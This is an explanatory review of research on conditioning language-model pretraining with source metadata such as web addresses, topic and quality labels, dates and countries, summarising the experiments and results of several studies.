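It is hard to tell how big the error might be, because the team trained each model only once. To estimate the variation, they took the ordinary model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The three averages had a standard deviation of only 0.1, but the runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so they would vary less than three models trained from scratch.

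More than half of the gain comes from one test, OpenBookQA, on which the ordinary model scored 46.0 and the model trained with addresses scored 51.2. On the other nine tests the average gain is about 0.5, and on three of them the model trained with addresses did worse. OpenBookQA scores also fluctuate a lot during training. The ordinary model had scored 50.2 after 48 billion tokens, before finishing at 46.0.

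The best evidence that the gain is real is that it recurred when the team repeated the comparison with other model sizes and other web datasets.

| Parameters | Dataset | Tokens | Ordinary | With addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DataComp-LM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DataComp-LM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DataComp-LM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
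| 8 billion | DataComp-LM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |

The model trained with addresses did better in all six comparisons. If addresses made no difference, this would happen about once in 64 tries. The gains are small, though, and the table doesn't show whether they would hold for current models, which train on a hundred times as many tokens.

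Training with addresses did not improve perplexity, which was 13.3 on held-out text, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. This is a problem for the JT-Safe argument that context helps by making the next token less uncertain, because the model trained with addresses answered more questions correctly without lower perplexity. Gao and colleagues note that other researchers have also found perplexity to be an unreliable guide to performance on such tests.

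### Steering with real and invented addresses

A model trained this way still responds to addresses after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each kind of test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They did not try out alternatives, as doing so might have fitted the addresses to the test questions. Placing the addresses before the questions raised this model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8. Since no training document came from these sites, the model must have relied on the words in their names.

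Real addresses had larger effects when the prompt contained no solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. OpenBookQA showed the same pattern, with scores of 48.4, 52.4 and 47.8. A base model continues the text it is given, which does not always produce the best answer it can give. A correct answer is more likely to follow the address of a trivia site than the address of 4chan.

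The Princeton team also had the models write 4,096 short passages from scratch and scored them with a classifier that detects toxic comments. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start made both models' passages less toxic, and the reduction was larger for the model trained with addresses. Part of the reduction may come from a change of subject, since encyclopedia topics give little reason for insults.

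### Whole addresses

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025). They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational pages. One model received each page's full address. Another received a classifier's whole-number quality score for the page's educational value. A third received a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each from a list of 24.

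Fan and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They repeated a long document's label at the start of every window it filled, which would have helped with the excerpts from the middle of books in Gopher's data. They also replaced the cooldown with a steady mixture in which a random 10% of documents had blank labels, so that the model could work without labels at any point in training.

Only the full address helped. With five solved examples in the prompt, it raised the average over nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The average was 46.6 with the quality score and 46.7 with the topic label. Without solved examples, the full address raised the average only slightly, from 46.7 to 46.9. The main comparisons at Princeton also used five examples, so neither team has shown much benefit for questions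 asked without examples.

Unlike domain names, many full addresses repeat the words of a headline, so a model can copy from them. For example, the full address of FineWeb's crème brûlée page names the dish, but the domain name doesn't. This copying probably explains why perplexity fell faster with full addresses in these experiments, although it hadn't improved at Princeton. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity during training, when the address was usually in the model's context, whereas the Princeton figure is for a finished model after its cooldown.

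They also tried the Princeton recipe, which includes addresses for the first 90% of training and then has a cooldown without them, but the model scored 46.7, the same as with ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software might explain why they couldn't reproduce the gain. The data could matter because pages selected for educational value resemble one another more than ordinary web pages do, so there are fewer differences for an address to indicate. But the Princeton team's gain was about as large on DataComp-LM's heavily filtered text as on C4, so filtering doesn't obviously explain the discrepancy. The Princeton team found a cooldown slightly better than a mixture, while this team found the reverse.

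Topic labels were more useful for steering than for training. To strengthen a label's effect, Fan and colleagues ran the model twice at each step, with and without the label, and exaggerated the difference:

score = s(no label) + γ · (s(label) − s(no label))

Here s is the raw number that the model assigns to a possible next token before converting to probabilities. The label has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect when γ is 1, and a stronger effect when γ is higher. With γ at 1.5 and a label for health articles, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of 50 medical prompts 9.07 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.01 without the label. The same procedure didn't help a model trained without labels, whose average went from 7.75 to 7.66. On history prompts both models improved, but the one trained with topic labels improved more.

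A high γ can also make the model's output factually wrong. With γ set to 2 and the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model generated the claim that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

A label can steer a model well without helping it learn. This may be because a model can usually infer a document's topic from its first few sentences, so the label soon becomes redundant during training. The label would still be useful when a model starts to write from a short prompt, which lacks those sentences.

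### Finer labels

*Beyond URLs*, the November 2025 paper with the probes for *Guardian* journalists, reports a second round of experiments with the same model and dataset, in which Fan and colleagues also used more detailed labels. The first quality score had only three values in this dataset because the dataset's creators had already removed every page that scored below 3. The new score kept the classifier's first decimal place and ran from 25 to 50. For the new topic labels, a language model wrote free-form descriptions of each document's topic and format instead of choosing from a list.

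| Label placed before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, 25 to 50 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 |

Both of the more detailed labels helped. With the detailed quality score, the model matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, the same number as with the full address. With the free topic labels, it needed 80 billion.

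These results are somewhat firmer than the earlier ones, because the team trained three models with each label that beat ordinary training and reported their mean scores. They didn't do the same for ordinary training, and its scores match those in the May paper on every test, so the comparison apparently still relies on one ordinary model. But a model trained with blank labels also averaged 46.7, so the ordinary model is less likely to have been unusually weak.

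The difference in detail may explain why the Princeton team had found topic labels useful and the May experiments had not. At Princeton, Gao and colleagues had a language model describe each document in two or three words, such as "technology leader biography". A model trained with these descriptions in place of addresses scored 56.6, almost as high as with addresses. Like the free labels in *Beyond URLs*, the descriptions could be as specific as the document required, whereas the May experiments had used only 576 combinations of topic and format for the whole dataset. All three sets of results would be consistent if specific topics help and broad ones don't. However, writing the specific topics at Princeton took about as much computing time as training the model.

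What a label describes must matter as well as how detailed it is. The quality score has 26 possible values, from 25 to 50, so it can convey at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. It still helped, while the 576 topic-and-format pairs, which can convey up to 9.2 bits, did not. Some of the pattern could also be chance, since a difference of 0.6 points is small.

Even a meaningless label had some effect. Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens before nearly every piece of text, and the average rose to 47.1. They found that the model's attention to these tokens came to vary with a document's quality, as if the model had made its own label. The Princeton team's experiment with scrambled addresses is a better-controlled test of whether a label's content matters.

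These results also limit how far the experiments support Feng and colleagues. A quality score or topic that a model produces from the text adds no information about the document's circumstances beyond what the text already contains. Yet detailed versions of these labels gave more than half the benefit of a full address. At least some of the gain from labels must therefore come from something other than restoring lost context.

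### Two labels, and labels at the end

In the May experiments, adding a quality score or a broad topic to the full address removed its benefit, with averages of 46.1 and 46.7. Neither of those labels had helped on its own, so in November the team combined the full address with the detailed quality score, which had helped on its own. The model learned faster at first but finished about level with one trained on plain text. The team has no firm explanation, but suggests for the May result that the groups a model forms from addresses may conflict with the groups that the other labels impose.

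This result suggests that the benefits of different labels may not accumulate, which matters for Feng and colleagues' proposal to record many circumstances for each document. But a quality score isn't a circumstance, and none of these experiments combined an address with a date or an author.

The November experiments also tried placing the label after the text. A label there can't help the model predict the document, so the team included the label in the training loss and trained the model to predict it from the text. The idea is that learning to predict the topic at the end leads the model to form a better summary of the document along the way. Free topic labels raised the average to 47.3, and the three-level quality score raised it to 47.1. The full address and the detailed quality score both gave 46.8, barely above ordinary training. The best of these models needed 80 billion tokens to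 match ordinary training on 100 billion.

The two quality scores rank in the opposite order from when they were placed before the text. The model predicted the detailed score very accurately, so the task wasn't too hard for it. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model put too much of its capacity into this task and left too little for others.

### Use in a large model

StepFun, a Chinese company, has also used the technique in a model that it released for general use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the model, which has 196 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 17.6 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as in the Princeton experiments. StepFun placed a readable line of metadata before each training example, giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source.

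For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun trained the model to predict the metadata as well as the text. With the metadata written as m and the text as x, the total loss for a document was

−log p(m) − log p(x | m)

StepFun then masked the metadata, which removes the first term. The team supposed that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so further training should go entirely into predicting the text. Gao and colleagues had found that training on the metadata at all was slightly harmful, though only in preliminary tests on much smaller models. The StepFun team doesn't mention a cooldown in its account of the method.

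StepFun's report doesn't isolate the effect of the metadata, because its detailed pre-training comparisons test only different designs for the model's attention mechanism. The published loss curve marks when the masking began, but the loss is averaged over different tokens from then on, so a change at that point couldn't show whether the metadata had helped. StepFun justifies the method by citing earlier research. Its use of metadata shows only that a developer considered it worth including in an expensive training run.

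Other models from 2026 use labels for different purposes. *MAPLE* (2026) describes models trained on news articles headed by their web address, country and continent, to help with questions whose answers vary by region. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models trained on annotated documents write an annotation before each answer, which is meant to keep their answers varied after further training. A model can write annotations only if it has learned to predict them, so these developers have a reason not to mask them.

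Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, return to CTRL's original aim of controlling what a model writes. They point out that an unlabelled model infers what kind of document it is in from the text so far, so whoever writes that text can change the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. A label supplied separately is harder to override. Their 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, receives its labels through a channel that the text can't alter. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, the labels mark which of 844 features are present or absent. Castillo and colleagues derived these features from the internal activations of another language model as it processed the same stretch.

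They also spliced pieces of different documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for prediction and forced the model to rely on the labels. MANCELLE-3B resisted attempts to override its labels much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size, resisted attempts to override its instructions. Those comparisons measure control rather than learning speed. The labels also describe what a passage contains, not who wrote it, when or why.

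Developers can also label documents without showing the labels to the model. For MNN-Pocket-0.3B, a small model released in November 2026, the developers labelled each document's domain, style, difficulty, quality and density of knowledge. According to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), they used these labels to choose which documents to include at each stage of training, and in what proportions.

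## Why do source labels help, and when do they hurt?

A web address can improve a model's scores even when the address is meaningless. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and used the same string for every page from the same site. The model trained with random strings scored 56.7, the same as the model trained with real addresses. This suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on what the name itself tells the model about a page, such as that "en.wikipedia.org" is an encyclopedia.

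### Groups without names

The Princeton team tried several other labels on the same 1.6-billion-parameter model, always ending training with a cooldown and testing without labels.

| Label placed before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain name | 56.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most common 0.2% of sites, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
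| Domain name for the most common 2% of sites, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by marking which documents belong together. Their example is web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which include both biographies and jokes like "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Labels, even meaningless ones, let a model associate the jokes with one group of sites and the facts with another, rather than having to learn from a mixture of the two.

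They suggest two things the model might do with these groups. It might identify the most useful groups and learn more from them, as if the developers had changed the mixture of training data. Or it might organise what it learns better without favouring any group. Their experiments don't distinguish between these hypotheses.

Real addresses and random strings scored about the same, but the team trained only one model with each kind of label, so these runs couldn't reliably detect a benefit of two or three tenths of a point from readable names. The results for common sites are also hard to interpret, because labelling the most common 2% of sites, which supply 65% of the text, gave a slightly lower score than labelling the most common 0.2%, which supply 42%. Gao and colleagues infer that labels for small sites help too, because neither score reached 56.7, but the differences are small.

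### Is a random string still context?

The result is awkward for Feng and colleagues, who want labels because of what they record about a document's place in the world. But random strings do preserve some document context. If h is the rule that turns each address into its own string, then

I(X; h(C)) = I(X; C)

where X is the text and C is the address. An ideal predictor could therefore save as much with the strings as with the addresses. A real model has to learn what each string stands for from the pages that carry it. After hundreds of pages of Montana news, KLYQ's string would predict much the same things as its name. This wouldn't work for a site with only one page in the data, where a readable name could still provide a clue.

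The topic labels are a more serious problem for the grounding interpretation, because they add no information about a document's circumstances beyond what its text contains. A language model wrote them after reading at most the first 1,024 tokens of each document, with instructions to consider genre as well as subject. The labels still scored within 0.1 of real addresses.

Feng and colleagues could reply that the tests were unsuitable because they mostly covered science and common sense, where the right answer doesn't depend on where or when someone wrote a page. Context should matter more for facts that vary by place or time, and *MAPLE* found that labels for source and region lowered perplexity on news from every continent tested, at least when the test articles had labels too. Readable names are also useful for steering a model, since one trained on random strings couldn't have responded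 to the Princeton team's invented addresses.

A useful test would be to shuffle the addresses so that each document received one from an unrelated page. The labels would look normal but would no longer group related documents. Neither the Princeton team nor Fan and colleagues report such a test. The closest is Fan and colleagues' model with blank labels, which received only the two markers that normally surround a label. It scored the same as the ordinary model, so marking the start of the text was not enough to help, although their five meaningless tokens did raise the average slightly.

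### The parts of an address

Fan and colleagues also trained models on separate parts of the address. For example, the parts of https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata are "https://", the domain name "en.wikipedia.org", and the path "/wiki/Metadata".

| Part placed before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Path only | 46.9 |
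| Full address | 47.7 |

The domain name and the path each helped less than the full address, which suggests that they provide different information. A domain name usually indicates the format and quality of a page, and a path usually indicates its topic. In the Princeton experiments, however, full addresses were only 0.1 better than domain names.

The path had a much larger effect on the training loss, which fell nearly as fast with the path alone as with the full address. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, since the path often repeats a page's headline. But the path raised the average score by only 0.2, which is another reason to doubt the JT-Safe assumption that a model learns more from text that is easier to predict.

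The researchers also measured how much attention the model gave each part when processing 100 documents. Much of it went to "https://", which didn't improve the scores. Language models often direct spare attention to a fixed token near the start of the text, called an attention sink. The amount of attention a label receives is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

### What labels change inside the model

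Fan and colleagues tested whether training with labels affects how a model represents documents. They trained probes, which are small neural networks, to identify which of 20 topics a page was about from the model's activations after at most 100 tokens. The models received blank labels during this test, so the probes couldn't get the topic from the label. Probes of the models trained with topic labels or quality scores did better than probes of the ordinary model, and more detailed labels gave a small but consistent advantage.

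The quality scores don't name a topic, so their effect on the topic probe fits the idea that labels help a model organise documents more generally. The ordinary model also scored lowest on the probe for document quality. But the ranking of the labelled models on the topic probe had no clear pattern, and the probes don't show that better representations caused the higher test scores.

The probes also support Fan and colleagues' suspicion that predicting a detailed quality score at the end of the text took up too much of one model's capacity. This model's activations, especially in its early layers, contained slightly more information about quality and less about topic than those of a model that predicted only three quality levels.

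### Thirty-two grammars

These probes suggest that labels make a model better at recognising what kind of document it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can also make a model worse at this. They used artificial text so that they could control exactly what each label revealed.

They generated each string as follows.

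1. Start with a single symbol.
2. Replace it with two or three new symbols, according to a list of rules.
3. Replace each of those symbols in the same way, and repeat until there have been five rounds of replacement.

A finished string had between 32 and 243 symbols. Each of the five rounds had two possible lists of rules, and the researchers chose one at random for each string, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible grammars. The label recorded the choices as five numbers, each 0 or 1.

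Higuchi and colleagues trained small transformers with no labels, or with labels giving only the first number, the first three, or all five. The models trained with labels received them for only half of the strings. Blank tokens replaced the labels for the other half and in the main tests. The loss excluded the label tokens.

The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a new string and had it write the rest. They counted a string as correct if the rules permitted all of it. The table shows the share of correct strings for prompts of different lengths.

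| Numbers revealed in training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First one | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| First three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, the model trained without labels completed 81% of strings correctly, while the model trained with full labels completed none. With 25 tokens, the two models were about equal. Full labels gave no clear advantage at any prompt length, and partial labels gave one only when the prompt was long enough.

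Probes of the models' activations gave similar results. At the start of a string, probes could identify the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but they did no better than chance for models trained with three or five numbers. The difference largely disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. This may explain why Fan and colleagues found no such harm, since their probes usually had 100 tokens of text.

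### Why a model might not learn to infer context

To continue an unlabelled string, a model has to infer from the symbols so far which grammar probably produced them, and predict how strings in that grammar continue. These tasks correspond to the two factors in the earlier formula for hidden context. A label identifies the grammar, so a model trained with labels gets less practice at inferring the grammar and better practice at predicting how its strings continue.

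Higuchi and colleagues use this trade-off to explain their results. A long prompt contains enough evidence for even a model with little practice to identify the grammar, and the model then benefits from having learned the individual grammars better. A short prompt contains little evidence, so the lack of practice matters more. They present this as an interpretation and don't prove that training must produce the trade-off.

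The account also has to explain why labels made almost no difference to the loss on unlabelled strings. After five symbols, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with full labels. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of each grammar made up for worse inference, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every measured position.

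The equal losses also make the score of 0.00 hard to interpret. The fully labelled model completed 74% of strings when given ten correct symbols, so when given only five, it must usually have made a mistake almost immediately. A model that gave impossible symbols a high probability should have had a higher loss. The failure might therefore depend partly on how each symbol was chosen during generation. For example, always choosing the most probable symbol can lead a model into strings unlike those it trained on. The probes are separate evidence that labels weakened inference, but they don't show that the effect was as extreme as a fall from 0.81 to zero.

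### Learning with a phrasebook

Giving a model extra information during training can help it later, even when that information is missing. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) studied this in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, using a translation task with six invented alphabets. To get from one alphabet to the next, a model moves the first character of a string to the end, then looks up each pair of characters in a phrasebook and replaces it with another pair. It has to do this five times and give only the final string. Each character in the answer depends on ten characters in the original, so the phrasebooks are very hard to work out from example questions and answers.

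The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to use phrasebooks that appeared in its prompt. They then trained it to translate with one fixed set of phrasebooks, masking the loss on the phrasebook entries and leaving out a random 20% of the entries it needed. The model learned the entries and could then translate perfectly without any phrasebooks. This took roughly a tenth as many examples as training without phrasebooks. The method failed if the phrasebooks were always complete, if their entries were wrong, or if the model hadn't first learned how to use phrasebooks.

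Their explanation concerns the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts the model after an error. If only one entry is missing, the gradient points clearly to what that entry should be. If many are missing, any of them could have caused the error, and the gradient becomes less accurate. Zhu and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the task with d translation steps and n characters in each alphabet:

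| Training | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Without phrasebooks | At least about n^(c·d), for some constant c |
| With phrasebooks and a special search procedure | At most about n⁶ · d · log d |

The first number grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the second grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The second result applies to a search procedure designed for the task. For ordinary gradient-based training with phrasebooks, they proved a comparable result only for two steps.

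This theory doesn't explain the gains from web addresses. The phrasebooks contained exactly what the model needed to learn, and incorrect ones were useless, whereas random strings worked as well as real addresses. The phrasebooks also stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise them. But the right label varies by document, so a model that doesn't receive it has to infer it from the text.

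### How to leave labels out

Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests one way to reduce the harm from labels. They left out phrasebook entries individually, so the model often had to supply a few missing entries while the others were still available. Higuchi and colleagues' models, by contrast, received either all the numbers chosen for that model or none. Leaving out individual numbers might have taught the models to infer each one, but Higuchi and colleagues didn't try this.

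Their results show that leaving out the whole label at random isn't always enough, since they did so for half of the strings. The Princeton and Swiss teams left theirs out for only about 10% of training. At Princeton, this avoided the severe drop that occurred when every document had an address. But that drop was probably a different problem, caused by the model never having trained on documents without addresses. It occurred even with five solved examples in the prompt, which gave the model plenty of text from which to infer the context.

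A cooldown gives the model practice without labels just before people start to use it. Zhu and colleagues' fastest method was similar but more gradual. They increased the share of missing phrasebook entries from zero to 100% over the first 60% of training, then trained without phrasebooks. Higuchi and colleagues didn't test a cooldown, so it's unclear whether one would have restored their models' ability to use short prompts.

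Developers could also put the label after the document and train the model to predict it, as Fan and colleagues did in some experiments. This gives the model direct practice at inferring context. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the labels came before the text, so predicting them taught the model only how common each label is.

### Does the same thing happen with real text?

The best evidence comes from the May 2025 experiments by Fan and colleagues, who tested each model using blank labels, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Solved examples lengthen the prompt and give the model more clues about what kind of text it is in.

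| Label in training | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, from a list | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address, then a cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Solved examples helped all four models trained with labels but made no difference to the ordinary model's average. Without solved examples, three of those four scored below the ordinary model. The three models that the team trained with combinations of labels also scored below the ordinary model on these short prompts. Higuchi and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, and Fan and colleagues say their results confirm it.

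But the effect is far smaller than with the artificial grammars. The largest drop was 0.9 points, and the differences come from single training runs. Solved examples also show a model how to format its answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more evidence about context. The effect may also be smaller in real text because a few ordinary words can reveal much of the context. The headline of the barbecue notice identifies the subject and the town, and the exclamation mark suggests an advertisement.

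Higuchi and colleagues advise developers not to give a model more metadata than it could infer from a typical prompt. The later finding that detailed labels work better than broad ones may not contradict this advice, because those tests appear to have given the model five solved examples, the condition in which labels are most likely to help. The advice is more of a problem for Feng and colleagues' proposal to record many circumstances for each document, because people often ask a model short questions without context, and training with detailed labels is most likely to do harm in those cases.

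## Do dates and places help a model keep conflicting facts apart?

If someone asks a language model when the school year starts, it will usually answer September. *MAPLE*, the study of labelled news articles mentioned earlier, uses this example because the answer is right in the United States and wrong in Australia, India and Japan. The model has probably trained on text from all four countries and may have learned each country's answer, but the question doesn't specify a country. A model that picks the most probable answer will therefore give the most common one every time.

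Time causes the same difficulty, since the answer to "Who is the president?" changes every few years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the length, subjects and wording of documents in three pre-training datasets also drift steadily over time. It found that models do worse the further a text's date is from their training data, especially if the text is newer.

Questions like these test Feng and colleagues' argument better than general benchmarks do, because random strings worked as well as real web addresses on those benchmarks. Someone who wants the answer for Japan has to be able to put "Japan" in the prompt, and the model has to connect that word with the right group of documents.

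### A year in front of each sentence

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) described a problem they called "averaging". A model trained on some text that says LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and some that says he plays for the Lakers may end up with little confidence in either. The Google team further trained T5, an older kind of language model that fills in blanks, on sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018. One version was trained on the plain sentences, and another on sentences preceded by the article's year, in the form "year: 2014". For comparison, the team also trained nine separate models, one for each year. The years came from the articles' web addresses or HTML, so they were mostly publication dates, which are more informative than the crawl dates that web datasets store.

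The main test used about 50,000 incomplete sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", each paired with a year. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps in wording with the correct one, and a perfect score is 100. The table also gives perplexity on names and dates that the team had blanked out in news articles.

| Training | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 |
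|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| Year before each sentence | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 |

The model trained on plain sentences often gave whichever answer was most prominent in the news across the whole period. It named Theresa May, who took office in 2016, as the British prime minister in 2011, while the model trained with years correctly named David Cameron.

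The gain of 1.5 points for 2010–18 is small, and the comparison favored the dated model. The plain model apparently received no year, so the gain reflects both training with dates and knowing which year the question is about. Averaged over all the test years, the gain grew with model size, from none at 110 million parameters to 2.1 points at 11 billion.

Dates might still add information that the text lacks, since only 3.9% of the news sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018. The year in the prefix was only approximate, as Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge, because an article from 2016 may describe events from the 1990s. The prefix also made the model easier to update. When the team trained both models further on news from 2019, the plain model lost accuracy on earlier years, while the dated model lost very little as long as no more than 60% of the new training examples came from 2019.

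### Knowing the answer but choosing the wrong year

A model trained without dates may have learned far more than its answers show. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers since 2000. The largest Llama 2 model had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. This suggests that the model represents the present date only vaguely, as do the scattered replies van Adrichem and colleagues got when they prompted base models for the year.

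Llama 2's F1 score was 17.2 when only the answers for 2022 counted as correct, and 55.9 when the answer for any year counted. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because having more accepted answers makes a lucky match more likely, but many of the answers marked wrong for 2022 were evidently correct for another year.

Zhao and colleagues then tried two ways of getting the model to give answers that were correct for 2022. Adding the year to each question, along with five examples whose answers were right for that year, raised the score from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, raised it to 27.9, even though the test questions no longer mentioned a year. The fine-tuning used 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, none drawn from the same Wikipedia pages as the test questions. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years didn't have this effect, so the model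 hadn't just learned the format.

Putting a date in the prompt recovered about as much as extra training did. But with either method, the model scored only about half of what it achieved when an answer from any year counted. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the web contains too little text about the most recent years. When they fine-tuned the model to other years, it did best with 2019.

### A separate model for each period

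A developer can also keep facts from different years apart by storing them in different networks. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into six slices of two years each, from 2013–14 to 2023–24. They trained a model with 480 million parameters, which they call an expert, on each slice. For a question about year *t*, they switch off the experts for later periods and combine the predictions of the rest:

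p(x) = Σ wₖ · pₖ(x), summed over every expert k whose period is not later than t

Here pₖ(x) is the probability expert k assigns to the next token x, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. In the better versions, a small extra network sets the weights based on the text. *TiMoE* presents this as the first such system trained from scratch, although *Time Machine GPT* (2024) had already described a series of models pre-trained under strict date limits.

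Text is sorted into slices by crawl date, so the barbecue notice from 2016 would go to the expert for 2019–20. This error is fairly harmless for this purpose, because it can only put text in too late a slice, so later knowledge can't get into an early one. A smaller leak is possible within a slice, since the expert for 2023–24 may use text from 2024 to answer a question about 2023.

Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from earlier and later years. They report up to 15% fewer errors from future knowledge. The best versions also scored about 3% higher than open models with around 3 billion parameters, which were given the year in the question. Six of the system's experts can contribute to a question about 2024, and together they have 2.9 billion parameters, about as many as the open models, although Faro and colleagues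 stress how small the experts are by comparison.

The combined system averaged 0.496 on eight general benchmarks, compared with 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text. Each expert was trained on only 9% to 25% of the tokens, and most knowledge doesn't belong to a particular two-year period. Dhingra and colleagues' one-model-per-year version had a similar weakness. It did slightly better than the dated model on news from the years it had trained on, but much worse on news from 2019 and 2020.

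### How a stated year selects a fact

An ordinary network can also learn to sort its facts by year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do this. They used Dhingra and colleagues' facts in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing 2010 to 2020 should change the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus.

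Blocking parts of the model from attending to the year showed that the information enters by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the year changes how the model represents the name "Cristiano Ronaldo". From the middle layers onward, information about the year also passes directly to the last word of the prompt, and later layers turn it into a preference for one club.

The researchers checked the first route by copying the activations for the name from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while answers for other years barely changed. A general "2010" signal, estimated from prompts about other people, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. So the year mostly brings out something specific to Ronaldo, as one would expect if the model had stored his clubs with their dates. The two routes work in parallel, and their separate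 effects add up to roughly their joint effect. The model relies more on the direct route for questions about sports teams and more on the name for questions about political offices.

Niwa and colleagues included only facts that a model got right for at least two years, and they left out smaller models because those got too few of the changing facts right. Their results therefore show how selection works when it succeeds, but not how often it fails or whether dated training text would make it succeed more often.

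### The same news with and without its country

Dhingra and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of labels in training from the effect of including the year in the test. *MAPLE*, by a team at George Mason University, separates these two effects for place labels. The team trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news from 18 countries. The models in each pair had the same design, training settings and articles, but one received each article with its web address, country and continent in front, while the other received only the title and text.

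The team also wrote a benchmark, LocalNewsQA. Its most important part is a set of 1,700 multiple-choice questions that don't name a country but have different answers in two countries. In one question, the correct paired programme names for a story about full-day kindergarten are "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. GPT-5.4 generated the candidate questions, and an automatic check searched for sources for both answers. Three people then reviewed a sample and accepted 46 of 50 questions of this kind by majority vote.

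Getting the Canadian answer right proves little if the model would give it for every country. The team therefore ran each question twice, once for each country, and counted a correct switch only if the model's preference changed in the right direction. With s for the score a model gives an answer, a switch requires both

s(JK-SK | Canada) > s(Pre-K-K | Canada)

s(Pre-K-K | United States) > s(JK-SK | United States)

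If the prompt doesn't give the country, the two versions of the question are identical and the rate is zero for any model. These are the rates when both models in a pair received the country in the prompt:

| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% | 2.8 points |

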